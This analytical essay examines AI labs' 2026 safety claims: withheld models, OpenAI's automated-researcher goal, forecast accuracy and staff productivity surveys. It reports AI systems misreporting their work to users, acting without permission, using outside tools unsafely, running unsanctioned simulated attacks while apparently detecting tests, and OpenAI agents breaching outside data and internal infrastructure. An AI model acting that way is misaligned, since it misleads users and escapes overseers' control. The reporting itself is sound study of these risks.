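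For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is uncertain from this index alone, but even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is ahead of the trend.

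This result also weakens what had been the sceptics' best argument, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on many tests, without any catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. On newer and harder tests, the version that Glasswing companies received scored well above GPT-5.5.

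A seven-month lead may still be consistent with earlier progress. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was about what one should expect given its greater size and the time that had passed, and that the new development was the ability to build models that large. He still thought its hacking abilities had become frightening enough to justify Glasswing.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret, because every benchmark that isolates this ability was too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI therefore counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The number was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, and the rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview. But Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, so the rise doesn't show how good the model is at finding flaws.

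Several companies praised Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite human researchers, but added that it had not found any new kinds of flaw. Anthropic had given these companies free credits, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as neutral. A start-up called AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off the model. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

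The most useful case is curl, a widely used data-transfer program and one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test because so little was left to find, but both Mythos Preview and its predecessors would look better on a program that nobody had scanned.

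A rough comparison in Epoch AI's notes suggests the same split. On Anthropic's private test that combines finding flaws with exploiting them, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, against 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model. On a separate test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time, against 16.6% for Opus 4.8, which is a much larger advantage proportionally.

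Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploitation was real but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The model's main advantage for defenders was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered, which saves a good deal of human checking. This is a fairly good result for Anthropic, which had claimed a leap in both abilities, because outside evidence strongly supports the claim about exploitation.

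On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. It also launched Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Nine weeks is long enough to build safeguards or to find more computing power, so the timing fits both Anthropic's explanation and the suspicion that it had lacked the chips for a general release. The safeguards favour Anthropic's account a little, because they made the product worse for some paying customers and a company that was only short of chips would not have needed them.

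The launch did not test the original warning. Epoch AI wrote two days later that wide access to abilities like these would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks, but customers who bought Fable 5 did not get unrestricted access to those abilities. If few attacks followed, the danger may have been small or the safeguards may have worked. GPT-2 is easier to judge because OpenAI eventually released the whole model to everyone.

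### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026. On 28 September, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company had cancelled the release because of the results of its own alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

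Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

The news reports relied on Jain's description of these tests, and the public could not try the model because it was never released. The AI Security Institute provided some indirect support when it published tests the same day of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor that OpenAI was already selling. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still,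 if GPT-6 Astra had trouble staying within its instructions, its successor plausibly did too.

The timing was bad for OpenAI, which was holding its annual developer conference the next day. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI probably lost few sales, because it kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). It also said it would build later versions on the same base model, so most of what it had spent on training wasn't wasted.

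A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI said it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better flagship. Some early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

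OpenAI also had selfish reasons to cancel. Its agents had targeted outside organisations during the summer, and Jackson writes that after they accessed Australian government medical data, the company did not tell officials for weeks. Another incident, with a model that OpenAI's own tests had marked as deceptive, would have hurt the company far more than a delay. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI believed its tests, but it does not show that the company would also cancel if the delay were a year.

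### Whether withholding a model is good advertising

The three cases differ in what they cost and in what the public learned about the product:

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | People use it for spam and fake news | People use it for hacking | It deceives users and exceeds its instructions |
| Evidence shown at first | Selected samples and a small public version | Benchmark results, soon followed by outside tests | OpenAI's description of internal tests |
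| Revenue forgone | None | Nine weeks of general sales, plus free credits | A few weeks of sales of an upgrade |
| Publicity gained | Worldwide coverage of a research project | Praise from large companies and attention from policymakers | Headlines about a deceptive model |

The first two announcements plausibly made the product more attractive, but all three should have if withholding a model were good advertising in general. OpenAI said that GPT-2 wrote too convincingly and Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was too good at breaking into software, so both warnings also described what the model could do. Glasswing was especially effective as marketing, whatever its purpose. It made the model available to large technology companies, some of which then published favourable reviews, and nine weeks later Anthropic had a related model to sell.

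In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Four weeks later it launched the model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The delay may have been entirely sincere, and the extra safety work seems to have been real, but the delay also signaled to potential customers that a remarkable model was coming.

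GPT-6.1 Astra does not fit the pattern. A business that hands whole projects to an AI system does not want one that lies about its work or does things nobody asked for. Cal Newport's comparison with a Ford truck that catches fire fails for most of the labs' warnings, but it suits this one quite well because the announcement resembled a product recall. Readers also learned that the model was more capable than its predecessors, and some may have taken its deceptions as a sign of intelligence. Any marketing benefit from this was small compared with the harm of disappointing developers on the eve of a conference.

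Investors' reactions are weak evidence about whether holding back Mythos Preview helped Anthropic. Jackson cites signs that investors were responding badly to talk of danger, and two weeks before the cancellation, AI-linked shares in Asia had fallen sharply after lab chiefs called for slower development, according to Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026). The fall is good evidence that calls for a slowdown alarm investors in the supply chain. But a slowdown would reduce orders for chips and data centres, so suppliers would lose from it even if the labs did not. The lab chiefs were also asking for a slower pace, which is different from saying that a product is too powerful to release.

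Labs also rarely withhold models. Zeff calls the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. If withholding models reliably brought in customers, labs would presumably do it more often, and weaker labs would do it to look stronger. The tactic might become less effective with repetition, but it is more likely rare because a model nobody can buy earns nothing and rivals soon catch up. Withholding a model is good advertising when the stated danger is the model's power, the wait is short and the company has something else to sell in the meantime. A warning that a model is close to building its own successor also presents the model's power as the danger, and a lab can give that warning without withholding anything.

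## OpenAI's dated goal of an automated researcher, and how company forecasts have scored

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it wanted "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026 and "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The interns would use a great deal of computing power to "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers. Sam Altman said that OpenAI might be totally wrong about this and had missed earlier goals "miserably".

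An intern would be a tool for human researchers, but a fully automated researcher would come close to full RSI.

### Roadmap, sales pitch and hazard notice

The dates seem to reflect OpenAI's actual research plans. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement (RSI) because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gives this a lower priority because RSI and automated safety research are more urgent.

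The dates also helped to justify OpenAI's spending, since anyone who doubted the company's research plans had less reason to pay for its data centres. In the same livestream, Altman presented a new corporate structure that would let OpenAI attract the money for those data centres. He put the company's existing commitments at about $1.4 trillion and said it would need "much more than this" if Pachocki's plans worked out.

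Altman gave the warning while answering audience questions, saying he could imagine the whole world wanting to study the matter together before a phase of recursive self-improvement began. Nine days later, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. It also described existing systems as nearer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, without explaining how it had measured this. OpenAI attributed the danger to future systems and argued that AI at about the current level, which included the products it was selling, needed hardly any new regulation.

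In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal regulation, reported "early signs" of RSI in current systems. It offered no measurements, and it defined RSI as AI development "itself accelerated by AI", which is broad enough to include researchers' use of code-completion tools. The blogger thezvi welcomed the statement in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* but thought OpenAI was not fully frank about the scale of the problem.

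OpenAI stood to gain from some parts of this proposal. It wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and the government's testing body to evaluate the most capable models without the power to block their release. But it also asked for certified outsiders to check the labs' measurements of progress towards RSI, which would make that progress harder to exaggerate.

### What March 2028 now means

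Six days after that proposal, OpenAI described the 2028 goal in much weaker terms. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, expected AI to do part of the research alongside people, and wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The wording changed again in September:

| Date | OpenAI's description of March 2028 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" |
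| June 2026 | AI "may" do "a significant fraction of our research", in tandem with staff |
| September 2026 | "an automated AI researcher", intended to work under human supervision |

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the June version. The Decoder treated it as a retreat from full automation in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. AFP, in a report carried by The Star, said OpenAI predicted that AI would design its successors with little human involvement by March 2028, a much stronger claim than Altman and Pachocki made.

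A "significant fraction" is also very easy to meet. Anthropic puts Claude's share at about 26%, so it could arguably have claimed to meet the June version of the goal in August 2026, a year and a half early. The October version would require AI to do the whole job.

### September 2026

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

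OpenAI supported this mainly with figures on how much its staff used AI agents. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000. Each active experimenter also ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

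These figures show that OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on AI, but not how much it speeds up their research. An agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. The number of experiments may have risen because OpenAI had more chips, as the company acknowledged. It also warned that the overall pace of progress probably would not rise as fast as these measures.

The success figures are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. The written account gives no success rate for tasks lasting a few days, although the definition includes them. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

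OpenAI has plausibly met the goal as it now defines it. In the summer study that Salvaggio cites, AI agents could set up experiments when researchers gave them the question, which is much like an intern's job. But the original goal was to "meaningfully accelerate" researchers, and the September definition omits that. OpenAI said its tools were speeding up research, but described this as an impression many of its staff share. Altman had also written on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it did.

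Outsiders could not check any of this directly. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked why spending per researcher had risen sharply in late July, and his best guess was that staff had been given the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise came from a new and possibly more expensive model. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the usage of each model. In June, OpenAI had asked for outside assessors to check this kind of measurement, but it did not cite any when it declared success.

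Even so, the announcement included much that an advertisement would have left out. OpenAI admitted that it did not know how to reach full RSI safely. It also disclosed that its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure in July, and that it then paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of it to other models, so the restrictions reduced total research less than the 59% suggests.

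### How a vague definition weakens a date

Unlike a general warning, a dated claim can be checked at a set time. If OpenAI had admitted in September that it had no automated research intern, the public would have learned that its plans were too optimistic.

A dated goal is much less useful if the company can decide afterwards what counts as success. As an invented example, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI greatly speeds up OpenAI's research. Under a loose definition, OpenAI would have a 95% chance of declaring success if this were true, and an 80% chance if AI helped only a little. By Bayes' rule, the declaration should raise the listener's estimate only to about 54%. If a strict definition lowered the 80% to 10%, the same declaration should raise the estimate to about 90%.

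OpenAI has used the term RSI just as flexibly. Three days after the September announcement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that AI agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days. He added that "This is not recursive self-improvement", although it was under the company's own June definition.

In October 2025, Altman said it was more useful to set a goal of an automated researcher and "define what that means" than to argue about the meaning of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could still define its 2028 goal by publishing a set of research problems chosen by outsiders, the amount of human help allowed, the success rate required and the name of an independent judge. Fortune describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and work with less human supervision,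 but no one can test whether supervision has fallen enough until OpenAI gives a number.

### How other forecasts have scored

One goal, which OpenAI graded itself, is not much of a track record. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers already regarded the labs' timelines as "marketing spin". The obvious test of this suspicion is to compare the labs' forecasts with other people's.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months, including his own. He took many of his questions from a panel that regularly asks experts and others for numerical forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up the panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), because public arguments about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. Its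 members include superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

These are some of the forecasts Todd checked:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
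| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

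Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were more optimistic than most, but still far too low. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. A good rule would have been to assume that whatever they expected in six months would take between six and 18 months.

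"Slightly" understates the error, since 18 months is three times as long as six. But the other groups' errors were often larger. The AI researchers expected to wait about 30 years for a result that arrived in less than two. OpenAI was also too cautious. In November 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

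Epoch AI examined a different set of predictions for the end of 2025 and found that the median was mostly about right. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model got 40.7%, but their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's results therefore depend partly on whom he compared the companies with and how far ahead they were forecasting.

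His questions are also not independent, because many of them depended on whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last. Nobody knew in early 2025 whether it would. It did, so people who had expected a slowdown were too low on many questions at once. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will do well in a period like this but badly in a slow one, and 18 months covers only one such period. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

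The verdict on company leaders is the hardest to check. Panel members answer fixed questions with numbers, but leaders often make forecasts in speeches and interviews, so someone has to decide what they meant. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an anonymous website that scores famous predictions against their exact deadlines, had judged five by September and counted four as misses. The misses included Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Five hand-picked predictions are too few to give a reliable rate. They also fit Todd's rule reasonably well, because a forecast can miss its deadline and come true a year later. Anthropic has since said that Claude writes 80% of the company's own code.

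### Whether company forecasts are inflated

The record supports a mild version of the charge. Company leaders tended to predict advances too early, as one would expect from their financial interests. But independent forecasters, who had less to gain, were wrong by more in the other direction, so a listener who trusted them and ignored the companies would have been less accurate. The independent forecasters have since moved towards the companies' view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found in spring 2026 that both experts and superforecasters on the panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months.

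Company leaders have advantages that could explain their accuracy. They see models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power they have ordered. They can also help make a forecast come true by directing their staff to work towards it, as OpenAI has done with automated research.

None of this tests the boldest forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Amodei expects AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* reports that in January 2026 he suggested AI might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to 12 months, or by January 2027 at the latest. Good benchmark forecasts are only indirect evidence about RSI, because they don't show when AI will be able to choose its own research questions.

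If Todd's rule held for OpenAI's second goal, a fully automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033, counting from the announcement in October 2025. The rule is based on forecasts over much shorter periods, so this range is very rough. Even early 2033 is far sooner than someone who dismissed the goal as marketing would expect.

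## Staff surveys of productivity, and the studies that tested them

When OpenAI announced its research intern in September 2026, it said many of its staff had the impression that its research had sped up. Anthropic relied more heavily on its employees' impressions and published figures for them. The value of those figures depends on how well people can judge AI's effect on their own work. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and reviews labs' claims about risk, has tested this directly.

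### The trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised controlled trial of AI coding tools. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined the 246 jobs before the toss, so they could not look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

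The developers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had forecast a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts a cut of 38%.

The slowdown is now a dated result. It was measured with early-2025 tools, used by experts who knew their code intimately and had to meet strict quality standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that AI could still be useful in other settings, and that later models might speed up the same developers.

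The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured speed is more relevant to the labs. After about 15 jobs each, the developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had slowed them to 0.84 times their speed without it. They overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, who submitted more than 800 tasks. AI cut the returning developers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

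METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks the coin toss had assigned to the no-AI group. METR had probably made developers more reluctant by cutting the pay to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

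The missing jobs were the ones where developers expected AI to help most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR said it believed that newer models sped developers up materially, but that this kind of trial could no longer measure the effect reliably. Such trials had been the best way to check people's impressions, and they became unreliable just as Anthropic's staff began to report much larger gains. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

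### Sixteen answers and a "very low" risk

Anthropic periodically publishes a report assessing the risks of its current models. In the February 2026 edition, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests that they could no longer support this claim, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

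METR saw the survey questions and other unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's argument. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45% chance and one who saw no chance had to give the same answer. At the start of the survey, Anthropic also told staff that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The survey described the abilities it asked about as ones "we don't expect to see".

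Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. Four then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that as a no. METR saw no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, but METR had only summaries of the conversations.

METR also objected that the survey asked about the wrong thing. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research, it would not have replaced the researchers, but progress could become much faster and bring some of the same dangers.

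METR published its findings in May 2026. It judged the evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on that basis alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested so and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions. Although METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, its access mattered because a reader of the risk report could not have discovered the missing answer.

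Anthropic ran a similar survey for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it held back in April. It published the answers of 18 employees in the system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had before, but this time it did not have that discussion. It still concluded, mainly from using the model every day, that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

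### Four meanings of "4x"

The same system card reported a much more famous number, a median estimate by employees that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI at all. It came from Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few huge answers, was also about four.

In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that nobody outside the company knew what this meant. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, described four possibilities:

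- Serial labour acceleration: AI is as useful to the company as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings.
- Parallel labour acceleration: AI is as useful as having four times as many employees of the same quality.
- Speed on current work: last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- Share of work done: AI does three quarters of the work and people do the rest.

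Making staff work faster (serial acceleration) is worth more than adding staff (parallel acceleration), because a larger workforce wastes some of its effort. A high share of work done by AI is harder to interpret, since people may spend a lot of time working out what to tell the AI. Redwood thinks AI doing 90% of the work would be much less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration.

Speed on current work can be high even when AI has barely helped with anything important. METR (2026) gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, the same work would have taken this many weeks without it:

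0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9

The academic could truthfully report a gain of almost 4x, even though the research went no faster and the website was not worth building by hand.

Anthropic's question was better. In a June essay that repeated the 4x figure, Anthropic said respondents' estimates covered "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless", which should exclude most such websites. It also thought the true gain was "somewhat lower", because many respondents might not have considered the subtleties of the question and METR had shown that developers can overestimate their gains. Answers could still be somewhat inflated, because a person can produce far more charts and tools for a project without finishing it much sooner.

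Redwood's own low-confidence guess was a serial acceleration of about 1.55x. It believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would also choose a figure nearer to 1.5x than 4x. If Redwood's analyst came to believe the figure was 4x, the analyst's median forecast for AI that automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Even a true serial acceleration of 4x would not make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Redwood estimates the combined effect with this formula:

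research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the serial acceleration, and compute is the growth in computing power for experiments. If both double, research goes twice as fast. If labour rises fourfold and compute stays the same, the result is:

4^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 2.15

Research of this kind improves algorithms, but models also improve because labs train them with more computing power. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast:

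(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

The exponents are a judgement, not a measurement. Redwood considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour as well, with compute making up the rest, and the choice changes the answer considerably:

| Labour exponent | Research speed at 4x labour | Overall progress at 4x labour | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
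| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

The last column matters because of Anthropic's acceleration threshold, the speed-up from AI at which its safety policy calls for more precautions. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the threshold was roughly a doubling, or two years of progress in one. A true 4x productivity gain would have crossed it with an exponent of 0.7 and fallen well short with 0.3.

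Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below 2x. It estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40x. In Redwood's formula, that implies a labour exponent of about 0.25, lower than any in the table. Redwood was very sceptical that employees working 40 times as fast would only double the rate of progress. But it said Anthropic might have meant only that its survey would show 40x by the time progress doubled. Redwood thought the survey mostly captured a general mood. Anthropic did not publish the calculation, so outsiders could not tell which it meant.

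With Redwood's preferred exponent, replacing the survey's 4x with Redwood's guess of 1.55x lowers the estimated speedup in overall progress from 1.75x to about 1.2x. Changing the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 also lowers the estimate, from 2.1x to 1.3x, so even a perfect survey would settle only part of the disagreement.

### Other ways to estimate the gain

METR tried to write a better survey. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, mostly outside the big labs, how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked how much more valuable their work had become to them, their team or their managers. The median reported speedup was 3x, but the medians for three versions of the value question were between 1.4x and 2x.

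These answers could still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to. Seven respondents answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

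The results suggest two rough corrections to Anthropic's figure. If its staff were reporting speed rather than value, and value increased less than speed as it did in METR's survey, 4x would become about 1.9x to 2.7x. If they also overestimated as much as the developers in the trial, it would fall to between 1.3x and 1.8x, a range that includes Redwood's guess. But both corrections are based on other people, and the second on people using much older tools, so Anthropic's staff could be better or worse judges of their own productivity.

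Another approach measures output instead of asking staff how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, asked what this implied about research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped only with coding, a formula like Redwood's gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

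This answer hardly depends on whether code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would move time from coding to other tasks, so they would have to write code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. The time they saved would give an overall uplift of 2.75x. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of the day coding and would need to write code only 4.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.9x.

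The estimate is much more sensitive to the value of the extra code. In the 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per job when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift would then be about 1.8x to 2.1x. Researchers may also write code of little use because coding has become fun.

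Kwa's central estimate of uplift was about 2.5x, which by Redwood's formula makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That is below the 2x threshold, but Kwa was not reassured, because the threshold covers only the speed-up from AI and labs are also buying more chips. By Kwa's calculation, if computing power grew eightfold in two years and uplift reached 3.5x, research would be about five times as fast while AI's contribution was still below 2x.

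### Reassurance and alarm from the same poll

Anthropic has used weak survey evidence to play down risk, whereas one would expect it to use such evidence mainly to raise alarm if the labs' warnings were only marketing. It used the 16-person survey to argue that the risk was very low, and in April it also used the 130-person poll to reassure. Its index of benchmark scores had shown its models recently improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the two periods. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed this mainly to advances by human researchers. It cited the poll as a further reason to think that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, because even the fourfold productivity gain reported in the poll would be too small to do that. Two months later it presented the same poll as evidence that AI was speeding up its work.

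These uses are consistent, since a large gain for each employee can produce a much smaller gain in overall progress. Anthropic also added caveats both times. But each reading suited the document it appeared in, because a low estimate of overall progress kept Mythos Preview below a threshold that would have required more precautions, and a high estimate of individual productivity made the June essay more striking.

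Better surveys would make it harder to interpret the results in a convenient way. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become. Redwood would rather survey employees who understand the different kinds of uplift than a representative sample. Ideally, it would have an outside organisation ask the same questions at every lab.

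## Anthropic's June 2026 essay "When AI builds itself"

The staff poll was part of the evidence in "When AI builds itself", an essay Anthropic published on 4 June 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, its research arm. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that AI was already speeding up AI development and might eventually take it over. They divided model development into engineering, such as writing code and running the training, and research, which means deciding what to test and interpreting the results. They wrote that in both, Claude could work out for itself how to reach a goal but was much worse than people at choosing the goal.

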